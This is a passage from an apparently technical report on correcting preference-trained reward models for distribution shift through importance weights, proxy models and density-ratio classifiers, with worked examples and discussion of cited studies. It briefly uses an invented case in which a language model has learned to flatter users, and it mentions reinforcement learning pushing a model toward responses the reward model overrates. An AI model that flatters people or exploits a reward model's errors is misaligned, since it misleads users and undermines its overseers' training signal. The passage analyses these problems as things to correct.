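The last row is the worst because it combines the chance errors of two samples. Over many repetitions, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.08 with the true probability, about 0.11 with a separately fitted probability, and zero with a probability fitted to the same data. Cross-fitting resembles the last row because it scores responses with a proxy that wasn't fitted to them, so it loses the benefit that Henmi and colleagues describe.

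*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2019) found the same ordering in sequential tasks. In a small grid world, denominators fitted to the same data gave lower errors than the true ones for each type of importance sampling tested. Denominators fitted to a separate dataset gave higher errors than the true ones when data was scarce, and roughly matched them when it was plentiful. Fitting to both datasets together gave errors in between for larger samples. With neural networks and 400 recorded runs of a simulated robot, the fitted denominators again gave lower errors on one task, but on a second the difference was not statistically significant.

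The rescaled row in the table suggests a smaller gain for reward models. The overall scale of the weights doesn't affect training, so the fair baseline is 0.847 instead of 0.928, and rescaling has already removed nearly two thirds of the error. When Hanna and colleagues tested fitted denominators on a task that involved steering a point toward a goal, they improved the plain estimator but made little difference to the rescaled one. In the grid world, fitted denominators improved both estimators.

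### Whether the advantage extends to long text

Hanna and colleagues prove that if the proxy can represent the source's true policy exactly, the fitted estimate converges to the right answer, with a large-sample variance no higher than that of the true weights. They leave open what happens otherwise. A large language model may come close to another language model, but it probably cannot exactly represent a source with a hidden system prompt, truncated sampling or several human writers. Losing the variance reduction is then a smaller problem than the bias from the wrong denominator, which more data does not remove.

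The theory also assumes far more data than parameters. Ackermann and colleagues' summarization dataset contains at most about 30 million response tokens, while even the small Pythia model they trained has a billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues warn that a proxy flexible enough to overfit can make the estimate highly variable, and they suggest using a validation set to choose the model and the amount of regularization. When they tracked a neural network proxy during training on the robot task, its probabilities were too low early on, which made the weights and the value estimate too large, but later the value estimate became too small. The error was lowest shortly before the validation loss reached its minimum, although stopping at that minimum still gave a lower error than using the true weights.

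A proxy that conditions on more history needs more data. In a toy task with two actions and five steps, Hanna and colleagues varied how much history the proxy conditioned on, even though the true policy used only the current state. With plenty of data, the proxy that used the full history reduced the error almost to zero. With small and medium samples, only the proxy that used just the current state had lower error than the true weights. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) explains this pattern mathematically. Conditioning on more history lowers the variance in large samples but increases the bias in finite ones. A language model conditions every token on all the earlier ones, so a text proxy uses the longest possible history. The developer can't shorten it without misrepresenting the source,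 which also depends on the whole prefix.

The most serious obstacle is that long responses rarely repeat. The fitted denominator was perfect in the example because A and B each appeared dozens of times and were the only responses the current model could write. Hanna and colleagues also assume in their illustration that the data include every possible sequence, and they note that the estimate is biased if one is missing. In preference data with two long responses per prompt, each response usually appears once, and nearly everything the current model might write is missing. The observed frequency of each response is then 0.5, which is also the denominator a proxy would give if it had memorized the data. Dividing by 0.5 for every response scales all the weights equally, so it has the same effect as omitting the denominator.

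A proxy that generalizes across prompts could still correct for chance variation in how often shared features appear. If the generating model writes lists half the time, the share of lists among 100,000 responses will typically be within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, so there is almost nothing to correct. The potential gain is larger for rare features. A style expected to appear ten times may easily appear seven or thirteen times, and a proxy that matched the observed count would correct an error of around 30%, or roughly 0.3 nats. This is much smaller than the proxy's own errors in the earlier example, which had a standard deviation of 2.8 nats even though its loss was nearly optimal.

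For a large fine-tuned proxy, memorization is the greater risk, so cross-fitting is the better default even though it gives up a possible reduction in variance. Liu, Hanna and their colleagues ran no experiments on text, so this judgment rests on the conditions of the theory rather than a direct comparison.

Fitting the denominator to the responses themselves makes sense when only a few numbers are unknown. Suppose an open model wrote the data from its full distribution, but nobody recorded the temperature. The developer can score the responses at several temperatures and keep the one that makes them most likely. The true temperature is among the candidates, and fitting a single number to millions of tokens leaves little room for overfitting. Henmi and colleagues' result should then apply, so in large samples the fitted temperature should work at least as well as the recorded one. The same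 reasoning favors using each model's observed share of a mixture over the share the dataset's designers intended.

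## Estimating the ratio with a classifier

A proxy language model estimates the probability of every token and multiplies hundreds of estimates together. A classifier instead takes a prompt and a whole response and estimates the probability that the current model, rather than the source of the data, wrote the response. The developer then converts this probability into an importance weight.

### From odds to weights

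Suppose the developer pools N_π fresh responses from the current model with N_μ responses from the data, all to the same prompts. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the current model wrote a given response in the pool is

c(x, y) = N_π · π(y | x) / [N_π · π(y | x) + N_μ · μ(y | x)]

The probability that the response came from the data, 1 − c, has the same denominator. Dividing c by 1 − c cancels that denominator, and rearranging gives

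π(y | x) / μ(y | x) = (N_μ / N_π) · c(x, y) / [1 − c(x, y)]

For example, a classifier might be trained on 20,000 fresh responses from the current model and 100,000 old ones from the source. If it gives a response a probability of 0.5 of being fresh, the response is equally likely to have come from either set, even though the old set is five times as large. The current model must therefore be five times as likely as the source to produce that response.

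A mistake in the class-size factor N_μ / N_π is usually harmless, because it multiplies every weight by the same constant. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, derive the identity correctly but invert the factor when they describe their implementation. They then divide all the weights by their average, which removes the mistake. A mistake matters if the correct factor varies between prompts. If the developer samples ten fresh responses for each coding prompt and one for every other prompt, coding responses get ten times too much weight, and coding pairs a hundred times too much.

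The full procedure is:

1. Divide the prompts into two halves, keeping all responses to the same prompt together.
2. For each prompt in the first half, sample as many fresh responses from the current model as the data contains, using the sampling settings that will apply when the reward model scores it.
3. Train the classifier on most of this half.
4. Calibrate it on the rest, so that about 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 really are fresh. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the log odds by one constant.
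5. Apply the classifier to the old responses in the second half, convert each probability to log odds, and subtract log(N_π / N_μ).
6. Add the results for the two responses in each pair and exponentiate.
7. Swap the halves and repeat.

With equal class sizes, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 give odds of 4 and 0.43, and the pair's weight is their product, 1.7. Using separate halves, as in cross-fitting a proxy, keeps memorized responses from getting weights that are too small.

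The procedure needs no new preference labels, but the developer must repeat it whenever the reward model needs refitting. Generating the fresh responses is the most demanding step. The developer can reuse the last few thousand responses from reinforcement learning for some of them if their prompts come from the same distribution, although the model was still changing while it generated them.

Step 6 assumes that the source wrote the two responses independently. If the dataset has pairing rules, or someone filtered the pairs, the developer can train the classifier on whole pairs instead. The classifier then learns the combined effect of the source mixture, the pairing and the filtering, even if nobody recorded them. The two responses should appear in random order. Otherwise the classifier could tell which one won, and the label would influence the weight. However, using pairs halves the number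 of training examples and roughly doubles the log ratios.

### Logistic regression and direct ratio fitting

A classifier trained with the logistic loss is one of several methods that fit a ratio without estimating either probability. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, use a general formula that covers many of them. Let w be the true ratio for a response, g the estimate, and f a strictly convex function, meaning one whose graph always curves upward. The Bregman divergence measures how far f(w) lies above the tangent line to f at g:

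f(w) − f(g) − f′(g) · (w − g)

It is zero when g equals w and positive otherwise. Averaging it over the source's responses gives a measure of error, but w is unknown. The term f(w) doesn't depend on the estimate, so we can drop it. In the remaining term, w · f′(g), the importance-weighting identity turns an average over μ into an average of f′(g) over π. This leaves a loss that requires only samples:

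loss(g) = average over μ of [g · f′(g) − f(g)] − average over π of f′(g)

Different choices of f give different methods. The table leaves out constants.

| Method | f(t) | Average over μ of | Plus the average over π of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | log(1 + g) | log(1 + 1/g) |
| Kullback–Leibler importance estimation (KLIEP) | t log t − t | g | −log g |
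| Least-squares importance fitting | (t − 1)² / 2 | g² / 2 | −g |

KLIEP, the direct method that Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007, requires the average of g over the old data to be exactly 1 instead of including that average in the loss.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, all three methods find the true ratio. Otherwise, they differ in which errors they penalize most. A small log-ratio error of ε on an old response adds about k · ε² / 2 to the loss, where k is w / (1 + w) for logistic regression, w for KLIEP and w² for least squares. At a ratio of 100, k is 0.99, 100 and 10,000 respectively. Least squares therefore concentrates on the responses with the largest weights. Those weights affect the reward model most, but a few unusual responses can determine the whole fit. Text can produce ratios in the thousands, so logistic regression is the safer default.

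In *Improving Maximum Likelihood Training for Text Generation with Density Ratio Estimation*, Song, Miao and colleagues (2020) object to classifiers because their probabilities are typically poorly calibrated and recalibrating them after every update of a text generator takes a lot of computation. They minimize a Bregman divergence directly instead. This computation is a smaller concern for a reward model that the developer refits only after tens of thousands of samples, because one calibration per refit is enough.

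The choice of loss still matters. Xiao and colleagues, who use the odds identity to compare human demonstrations with a model's own samples, list the hinge loss as an option for their method. It would be unsuitable for computing weights, because its best solution shows only which source is more likely, not by how much.

### When the sources are easy to tell apart

A classifier learns the ratio from responses that either source could plausibly have produced. If the data contain almost no such responses, they can't determine the odds.

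Suppose the classifier's odds imply that a large group of the current model's responses is a million times rarer in the source. Among 100,000 source responses, we would expect to find about 0.1 from that group. Finding none would be unsurprising whether the true ratio were a million or a trillion. When none of n samples falls in a group, the 95% upper limit on the group's probability is about 3/n. With 100,000 examples per class, we can therefore confirm a ratio of about 33,000, or 10.4 nats, but nothing much larger. An average difference of 0.25 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 200 tokens, so the true ratio for a long response can reach e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹.

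The same limit applies to very small ratios, which are more common because the developer is weighting old responses, most of which have become much less likely under the current model. Two old responses with log ratios of −20 and −40 should have weights that differ by a factor of about 500 million. If no fresh response resembles either of them, the classifier has no data for telling them apart.

The odds that a saturated classifier gives depend largely on early stopping or regularization during training. When a classifier can separate the classes perfectly, the logistic loss keeps falling as its scores grow. A correctly classified response has a loss of 0.000045 at log odds of 10 and 0.000000002 at log odds of 20. The difference in loss is negligible, but the corresponding weights differ by a factor of 22,000. Temperature scaling doesn't help if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration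 data, because larger scores then always fit better.

The next table shows how quickly the evidence disappears. It uses the same approximation as for a proxy's errors, that the log ratio is normally distributed with a variance of twice the KL divergence.

| KL divergence per response | Error rate of the best possible classifier | Mistakes in 200,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 24% | 48,000 |
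| 3 nats | 11% | 22,000 |
| 6 nats | 4.2% | 8,300 |
| 20 nats | 0.08% | 160 |
| 50 nats | 0.00003% | fewer than 1 |

Exact weights also become impractical in this range, but the problem is visible in their tiny effective sample size. A regularized classifier can produce moderate weights that look usable, so the problem is easier to miss.

### Intermediate distributions

Telescoping estimation divides a large ratio into smaller ones. The developer chooses distributions p₁, p₂ and so on that lie between the source and the current model, and multiplies the ratios of neighbors:

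π / μ = (p₁ / μ) · (p₂ / p₁) · … · (π / p_K)

A log ratio of 50 nats can be split into ten steps of 5 nats. Each step then has odds of about 148 to 1, small enough to verify with a few thousand examples per class.

Saved checkpoints of the current model are obvious candidates for the intermediate distributions. The developer can compute the ratio between two checkpoints exactly from their log-probabilities, so only the step from the unknown source to the nearest known model requires a classifier. That nearest model can be a proxy μ̂ fine-tuned on the old responses:

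π / μ = (π / μ̂) · (μ̂ / μ)

The developer computes π / μ̂ and estimates μ̂ / μ by training the classifier to distinguish the proxy's samples from the data. Suppose the current model is 20 nats from the source, but the proxy is only 0.02 nats per token from the source, or 2 nats for a 100-token response. By the same approximation as in the table, even the best classifier would misclassify about 16% of responses from the source and the proxy, so the samples provide plenty of evidence about their ratio. The classifier then only has to correct the proxy's errors, rather than estimate the whole shift.

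Another approach divides the response itself. The developer cuts an old response after every 20 tokens and has the current model write the next 20 tokens from each cut. A classifier learns to distinguish these segments from the originals, given the same beginning. Its odds estimate

π(segment | beginning) / μ(segment | beginning)

and the product over all segments is the ratio for the whole response. However, errors accumulate over the segments as a proxy's errors do over tokens, although there are fewer terms.

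### Mixture denominators

A ratio stays bounded if its denominator includes some of the current model's own distribution. For a share a between 0 and 1, the relative density ratio is

φ = π / [(1 − a) · μ + a · π]

It can't exceed 1/a. The fraction in Ackermann and colleagues' formula is this ratio with a = 0.1.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, estimate φ, cut off its largest values and convert the result back to the ordinary ratio:

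w = (1 − a) · φ / (1 − a · φ)

The conversion magnifies errors near the upper limit. With a = 0.5, φ = 1.98 corresponds to a weight of 99, and φ = 1.99 to a weight of 199, so an error of half a percent doubles the weight. This is why the method needs the cutoff. (At a = 0.5, φ is twice the output of a classifier with equal class sizes, and the conversion is the odds formula again.)

Liu, Fan and their coauthors prove that regression with these weights learns at a nearly optimal rate under certain conditions, including that the number of unlabeled samples grows fast enough relative to the number of labeled ones. A developer can sample as many responses as needed from the current model, but if the source of the dataset's responses is unknown, the developer may have no responses from it beyond those already in the dataset.

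Using φ itself as the weight avoids the conversion, but it biases the weighted average if all the data came from μ. There is no such bias if the labeled data is a mixture of pairs from μ and pairs from the current model. If 10% of the comparisons are newly labeled pairs from the current model and the developer weights the whole pool by φ for pairs, no weight exceeds 10, however far the model has moved. A small number of new labels therefore limits the variance as well as adding information.

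Song and colleagues trained text generators on a mixture of this kind, which combined real text with the generator's own samples. They weighted each item by the estimated ratio of its probability under real text to its probability under the mixture. They report that the mixture without weights worked no better than real text alone. On a synthetic task, adding the weights lowered the negative log-likelihood, their measure of text quality, from 5.53 to 5.09 (lower is better). Ackermann and colleagues did not include this unweighted control in their work on reward models. However, Song and colleagues' generators were much smaller than current language models.

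### Ratios of features

A classifier can also work with a summary of the response, such as its length or a vector of numbers from a text encoder. Suppose T(y) is this summary and t is one of its possible values. The probability that a response has summary t is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that share it. Writing π(y) as w(y) · μ(y), and omitting the prompt, we get

π_T(t) / μ_T(t) = Σ w(y) · μ(y) / μ_T(t), over all y with T(y) = t

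The fraction μ(y) / μ_T(t) is the probability of y among the source's responses with summary t. The ratio of features is therefore the average true weight among the responses that share those features. Averaging never increases the spread of the weights, so in large samples a coarser summary never gives a smaller effective sample size.

Whether the result is still correct depends on the reward model's loss L. The true average loss minus the feature-weighted average is

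Σ μ_T(t) · Cov(w, L | T = t)

where the covariance is over the source's responses with summary t. It is zero if the true weight is constant within each group, because the features then capture the whole shift. It is also zero if the loss is the same for all responses in a group, because it then doesn't matter which of them the current model prefers.

In this invented example, the current model has learned to flatter the user:

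| Response | Probability under μ | Probability under π | True weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, plain | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Short, flattering | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Long, plain | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Long, flattering | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.2 |

The true average loss under the current model is 1.02. Both models write short responses half the time, so a classifier that uses only length gives every response a weight of 1. The weighted loss is 0.48, the same as with no weights. With a classifier that uses only tone, the weighted loss is 1.02, so ignoring length adds no error.

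The summary should include whatever labelers respond to, even if the current reward model doesn't use it. The reward model's internal features determine its scores, but the loss also depends on the labels. For example, if the amount of flattery has changed but the reward model has never learned to detect flattery, its features may not capture the change.

### Formatting, length and human authorship

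A classifier uses any difference that helps it, including ones unrelated to quality. The old responses may have lost their line breaks in storage, end abruptly at a 100-token limit, or name another company's assistant. Any of these can separate the classes almost perfectly. The classifier then saturates, and the weights lose any information about the differences that labelers care about.

The developer should therefore clean both sets of responses the same way, with the same length limit and treatment of spaces and markup. The clean-up shouldn't remove differences that affect preferences. If the current model writes longer answers and labelers like long answers, removing the difference in length hides part of the shift. The same applies to bulleted lists if they affect labelers' choices or the reward model's scores.

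Human-written responses are the hardest case, because a classifier trained on human and machine responses learns to detect machine text, and its output can depend on small signs such as typing errors. A weight close to zero may be correct, since the current model might almost never write such a text, but applying it effectively discards the human-written comparisons. A developer who wants to keep them can restrict the classifier to features such as topic, length and the points covered. This assumes that, among responses with the same features, the signs of human authorship don't affect the reward model's average loss.

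### Classifier and language-model weights compared on text

In 2023, Lin and colleagues compared classifier weights with language-model weights for predicting readers' average response to one collection of texts from responses to another. They split each of three datasets into a source and a target. They knew the readers' responses to both, so they could check the predictions.

The classifier was a logistic regression on the output of MPNet, a sentence encoder, and was trained on about a tenth of the texts. The language-model weights came from each text's probability under GPT-3 after a short description of the source and after one of the target, such as "You are writing a positive statement". The third method was to train a model to predict responses on the source and apply it to the target without weights. The errors below are root-mean-square errors divided by the standard deviation of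 the target responses.

| Source and target | No weights | Classifier | Prompted GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews: musical instruments to office products | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.035 |
| EmoBank sentences: mostly positive to mostly negative | 0.903 | 0.832 | 0.378 |
| Hate speech data: Reddit comments to Gab comments | 0.351 | 0.257 | 0.943 |

The Amazon result is weak evidence about classifiers because Lin and colleagues used the known probabilities with which they had assigned reviews to the two sides, not a trained classifier's output. Without that result, each method has one win. On EmoBank, the classifier had only 529 training texts, and its estimate moved in the right direction but remained significantly different from the target. It did, however, give its highest weights to suitable texts, including a headline about a fatal helicopter crash. On the hate speech data, GPT-3's average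 estimate was close to the target, but the estimates varied so much that the confidence interval included both the source and the target.

Lin and colleagues attribute this instability to the tiny probability of any particular text, which lets small differences in probability produce large changes in the ratio. For the middle half of the Amazon source reviews, the weights, which are ratios between GPT-3's two probabilities, ranged from about 8 to 300,000.

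The comparison supports the general expectation that weights estimated with a classifier vary less than those computed with a language model but also correct less, perhaps too little. It is too old and too small to settle which method is better now. Lin and colleagues only prompted GPT-3, and a proxy fine-tuned on the source's responses would probably have fitted those responses better. They also estimated averages for mostly short texts and didn't train a reward model with the weights.

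### Classifier weights for reward models of ad clicks

Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) train reward models with classifier weights in *Beyond IPS*, although their data is about advertising. A company wants to use records from its existing system to choose between several new rules for selecting ads, but it doesn't know the probability with which that system showed each ad. A reward model trained on the records predicts clicks on the ads that each new rule would have chosen.

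Their classifier has one class for the existing system (class 0) and one for each candidate rule. For a user-ad pair z, the weight for candidate j is q(j | z) / q(0 | z), where q is the classifier's predicted probability. They average this ratio over the candidates, so that one reward model can serve all of them, and cap the result at 100. They train the classifier and the reward model on separate folds and calibrate both.

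In a simulation with known click rates, they ran 350 trials with up to six candidates each. They measured how often the reward model identified the best candidate and the average percentage error in its click-rate estimates. Overlap is the intended effective sample size of the true weights as a share of the data.

| Overlap | Best candidate found, unweighted | Best candidate found, weighted | Error, unweighted | Error, weighted |
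|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 67% | 81% | 7.20% | 2.65% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 87% | 91% | 2.58% | 1.94% |
| 0.7 and above | 96% | 98% | 1.59% | 1.86% |

Weighting helped most when overlap was low. In the 22 trials where the effective sample size of the estimated weights was about a tenth of the data, weighting raised the success rate from 41% to 73% and reduced the error from 12.2% to 3.6%. When overlap was high, weighting slightly increased the error, presumably because there was little shift to correct and the weights added noise. Training a separate reward model for each candidate was less accurate than training the shared one at every level of overlap in the table.

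Without a reward model, using the same classifier ratios to average the recorded clicks found the best candidate in only 60% of low-overlap trials. Combining the weighted reward model with a weighted average of its errors on the recorded ads, known as a doubly robust correction, raised the success rate to 90%. Caps of 10, 20 and 100 gave nearly the same errors. A cap of 1, which prevents any record from counting more than usual, removed most of the benefit at low overlap.

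A further experiment demonstrates how missing features hide a shift. The classifier normally used three numbers describing the user and three describing the ad. Malmir and colleagues replaced one, two or all three of the ad's numbers with zero:

| Ad features hidden | Rank correlation with the true ratios | Effective sample size, share of data | Best candidate found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.59 | 90% |
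| One | 0.37 | 0.69 | 86% |
| Two | 0.24 | 0.81 | 83% |
| All three | undefined | 1.00 | 84% |

With all the ad features hidden, the classifier couldn't distinguish the candidates from the existing system, so every weight was the same. The effective sample size therefore looked perfect, although the shift hadn't changed. In the top row, a correlation of only 0.47 with the true ratios was enough to improve the reward model substantially. Removing the calibration step made little difference, which suggests that the information available to the classifier mattered more than calibrating its probabilities.

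The results on real traffic are much weaker. The weighted reward model found the best of five candidates in 20 of 50 random subsamples, compared with 18 for the unweighted model and an expected 10 for guessing. The candidates were nearly tied, and the top two changed places in 24 of the 50 subsamples. Weighting did reduce the error in the estimated click rates from 14.1% to 11.6%.

The simulation is far easier than reweighting text. Six numbers describe each case completely, whereas a response has hundreds of tokens. Every rule chooses from ten randomly drawn ads, which keeps the candidates fairly close to the existing system, and even the low-overlap trials had target effective sample sizes of 25% or 35% of the data. For a pair of long responses, the effective sample size can be a small fraction of 1%. The simulated records also contain each ad's exact click probability instead of a noisy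 click, so a heavily weighted record can't distort the reward model the way a mistaken preference label can. Finally, the reward model only ranks a few fixed candidates, while reinforcement learning keeps pushing the language model toward responses that the reward model overrates.

The design of the experiment does carry over. The weighted and unweighted reward models have the same architecture, data and training, so any difference between them comes from the weighting. The same test on preference data would measure the result with fresh labels on the current model's responses.

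### Related methods on preference data

Recent work applies similar tools to preference data, but for other purposes. Higuchi and Suzuki use the logistic loss to fit the ratio between the distributions of unpreferred and preferred responses, and train the language model directly with it. Their ratio reflects which responses people like, but an importance weight has to reflect which responses the current model writes. Their good benchmark results are therefore not evidence of whether a classifier can correct a reward model for shift.

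*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* addresses shift in reward models by reducing the difference between the sources in the model's internal features, rather than using that difference to reweight the data. An extra output of the reward model, the critic, learns to separate labeled source responses from unlabeled target responses. The shared language model learns features that make them hard to separate, while the reward output learns from the labeled comparisons. The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another and remains meaningful when the two have no responses in common.

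The method can therefore be used where importance weights would fail completely, such as when transferring preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese. Its accuracy on that transfer averaged 66.1%, compared with 62.1% for a reward model trained only on the English comparisons. On a transfer from short arguments to long essays, its correlation with human ratings was 0.58, barely higher than the 0.57 for two simpler methods and far lower than the 0.86 for a model trained on labeled essays.

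Making the sources indistinguishable has its own risk. If the current model has become more flattering, flattery distinguishes new responses from old ones, so training encourages the reward model to discard that feature. Importance weighting would instead give the old flattering responses more influence. The paper's experiments don't include importance weighting as a baseline, so they don't show which approach works better when the sources partly overlap.

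## How errors in the ratio change the fitted reward model

How an error in an importance weight affects the fitted reward model depends on how the error varies between pairs and on whether the model is misspecified. A modest error can skew every score in the same way, even though some errors of many nats have no effect.

### The shift in the parameters

With exact weights and unlimited data, training ends at θ*, the parameters with the lowest average loss on the current model's pairs. The weighted slopes balance there:

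average over μ of w · ∇L(θ*) = 0

Here L(θ) is the loss on one pair, averaged over the labels people might give that pair. Its gradient ∇L(θ) lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter.

With estimated weights, training ends at another point, θ̂, where the average of ŵ · ∇L(θ̂) is zero. If θ̂ is close to θ*, its gradient is roughly the gradient at θ* plus the matrix of second derivatives times the distance moved. Substituting this into the second condition, subtracting the first and solving for the distance gives

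θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹ · average over μ of (ŵ − w) · ∇L(θ*)

H, the Hessian, is the weighted average of the second derivatives and measures how sharply the loss curves. Where the loss is nearly flat, the inverse of H is large, so a small error in the weights can change the fitted parameters a lot.

For a reward model, the gradient has a simple form. If d is the difference between the two rewards and p is the true probability that people prefer the first response, then

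∇L = (σ(d) − p) · ∇d

A weight error therefore does damage only on pairs where the reward model's predicted probability, σ(d), is wrong.

We can also write the shift in terms of the log-ratio error ε, since ŵ = w · e^ε. The factor w turns an average over the old pairs into an average over the current model's pairs, where the gradient averages zero at θ*. What remains is a covariance:

θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹ · Cov(e^ε, ∇L(θ*)), over pairs from π

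Overestimating the log ratio by 3 nats multiplies a pair's weight by about 20. This raises a weight from 0.001 to 0.02, which hardly affects the fitted reward model, but it also raises a weight from 5 to 100. Accuracy therefore matters most for pairs that the current model often generates.

*A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for weighted linear regression. It bounds the squared error in the fitted coefficients by a sampling term that shrinks as the data grow, plus a term that is proportional to the average squared weight error and does not shrink with more data. The second term also grows as the smallest curvature of the loss approaches zero, as the inverse Hessian would suggest. But it stays positive even when the linear model is correct, where the first-order formula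 gives no shift, so the bound is too pessimistic in that case.

### Errors that cancel

Multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change the fitted parameters unless the developer adds a penalty on large parameters. In that case, larger weights make the penalty weaker relative to the rest of the loss. Dividing the weights by their average prevents this.

An error that depends only on the prompt changes how much each prompt counts. If the weights for coding prompts are all ten times too large, the answers within each coding prompt still have the right relative importance, but coding has too much influence on the reward model and everything else has too little. In principle, the developer can remove such errors by dividing each weight by the average for its prompt. UltraFeedback, for example, has up to six pairs per prompt. If a dataset has only one pair per prompt, this step sets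 every weight to 1, which removes the correction along with the error.

Random errors unrelated to a pair's content also leave the parameters in the right place on average, because their covariance with the gradient is zero. They still waste data. If the log-ratio errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s and independent of the true weights, they multiply the effective sample size by e^(−s²):

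| Standard deviation of the log-ratio error | Remaining share of the effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.3 nats | 91% |
| 1 nat | 37% |
| 2 nats | 1.8% |
| 2.8 nats | 0.04% |

The last row is roughly the error of the nearly optimal proxy language model considered earlier, for a pair of 100-token responses. Even if these errors caused no bias, the weights would be useless. In practice, a proxy's errors probably depend on style and length, so they can cause bias as well as make the weights useless.

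### When the reward model is correctly specified

Suppose some parameter setting gives the true preference probability for every pair. That setting minimizes the loss on each pair, so it also minimizes any weighted average of those losses. Errors in the weights then cause no bias, however large, if they depend only on the pair and the weighted data still contain enough kinds of pairs to determine the parameters.

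Reweighting is useful only because reward models are misspecified. If the model were correctly specified, the weighted and unweighted fits would converge to the same parameters, and the unweighted fit would have the lowest variance in large samples because it is ordinary maximum likelihood.

A reward model can be misspecified because it is too small, because it lacks a relevant feature, or because the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong. The formula implies that if response A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, then A beats C with odds of 6 to 1. A pool of labelers with different tastes may not follow this rule, even if each labeler does. Ackermann and colleagues therefore assume that the true human reward is generally outside the set their reward model can represent.

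The protection from correct specification disappears if the weights depend on which response won. Suppose people prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs, and an error makes the weight 1.5 times larger whenever the longer response won. The weighted data then show the longer response winning

0.6 × 1.5 / (0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4) = 69%

of the time. A perfectly flexible reward model will learn 69%, and more data will only make it more certain.

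A classifier trained on whole pairs can make this mistake in an extreme form. Many datasets store the winning response first. The fresh pairs from the current model have no labels, so their order is random. Consider a pair of responses, a and b, where a wins with probability p. In the old data, the order (a, b) appears with probability p and (b, a) with probability 1 − p, but each has probability ½ among fresh pairs. A perfect classifier would therefore give these weights:

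- Record where a won: w / (2p)
- Record where b won: w / (2(1 − p))

Multiplying each weight by how often that record appears gives w/2 in both cases, so a and b win equally often in the weighted data, regardless of which one people preferred. The reward model learns to give all responses the same reward, and a more accurate classifier removes the preferences more completely. Shuffling the two responses within each old pair before training the classifier prevents this.

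### A worked example

A preference dataset might contain two kinds of pair. In kind A, such as questions that need an explanation, the longer response wins with probability 0.8. In kind B, such as questions with a one-line answer, it wins with probability 0.4. Kind A makes up 80% of the old data, but the current model produces the two kinds equally often.

The reward model has a single parameter, the extra reward for being longer, which it applies to both kinds. It therefore predicts the same probability q that the longer response wins in every pair. Setting the weighted gradient to zero makes q the weighted average of the two true probabilities:

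q = (0.8 · w_A · 0.8 + 0.2 · w_B · 0.4) / (0.8 · w_A + 0.2 · w_B)

The exact weights are 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for B.

| Weights | Weight of A | Weight of B | Fitted probability | Average loss on the current model's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.625 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| B capped at 1.5 | 0.625 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.678 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.706 |

With separate parameters for A and B, the fitted probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.4 in all three rows.

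Even with exact weights, this reward model still favors the longer response in kind B, where people usually prefer the shorter one. Because the model has a single parameter, weighting can only give the best compromise.

All three fits also rank every pair the same way, but this changes if reinforcement learning pushes the current model further toward kind B. If B makes up 90% of its pairs, the exact weights give a fit of 0.44, so the reward model begins to favor shorter responses. Capping B's weight at 1.5 gives 0.50, so the reward model scores both lengths equally. Without weights, the fit stays at 0.72 and the reward model still favors longer responses, although people mostly prefer the shorter ones.

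The first-order formula is reasonably accurate here. The parameter is the log odds of q, which is 0.405 with the exact weights and 0.944 with no weights. The formula predicts a shift of 0.5, compared with a true shift of 0.539. For the capped weights, it predicts 0.167, compared with a true shift of 0.214. Dividing the capped weights by their average, 0.8, improves the prediction to 0.208, because it removes a change of scale that affects the formula's prediction but not the fitted parameter.

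Ackermann and colleagues use a different argument to show that ordinary training can leave a gap in loss that more data does not close. They bound the gap by the sum of two differences. The first is the loss of the ordinary reward model on new pairs minus its loss on old pairs. The second is the loss of θ* on old pairs minus its loss on new pairs. Only the sum must be nonnegative, although they say that both differences are positive whenever the two distributions differ. In this example, the first is 0.113 and the second is −0.049, because kind B is harder to predict and the new pairs contain more of it. The actual gap is 0.033, so their conclusion that a gap can remain is correct.

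With a small sample, the exact weights aren't the best choice even here, because they give a fifth of the data half the influence, which makes the fitted probability more variable. The capped weights have the lowest mean squared error between about 9 and 44 comparisons, based on large-sample approximations for the variance. The exact weights are better above that range, and leaving the data unweighted is better below it.

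Malmir and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the cap in their advertising simulation. When the true effective sample size was about 30% of the data, a cap of 5 gave an average click-rate error of 3.20%, compared with 2.10% to 2.62% for caps of 10 or more. When it was 90% or more, there was little shift to correct, and a cap of 1 gave the lowest errors.

### A bound on the excess loss

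The first-order formula requires small shifts and an accurate Hessian, which is impractical to compute for a model with a billion parameters. A cruder result needs neither. Suppose that no comparison can have a loss above C. If all rewards lie between −5 and 5, for example, C is log(1 + e¹⁰), or about 10. Let E be the average of |ŵ − w| over the old data, and let L_w(θ) and L_ŵ(θ) be the average losses with the exact and estimated weights. For any parameters θ, the two averages differ by at most C · E, since each comparison contributes at most C · |ŵ − w| to the difference. Therefore

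L_w(θ̂) ≤ L_ŵ(θ̂) + C · E ≤ L_ŵ(θ*) + C · E ≤ L_w(θ*) + 2 · C · E

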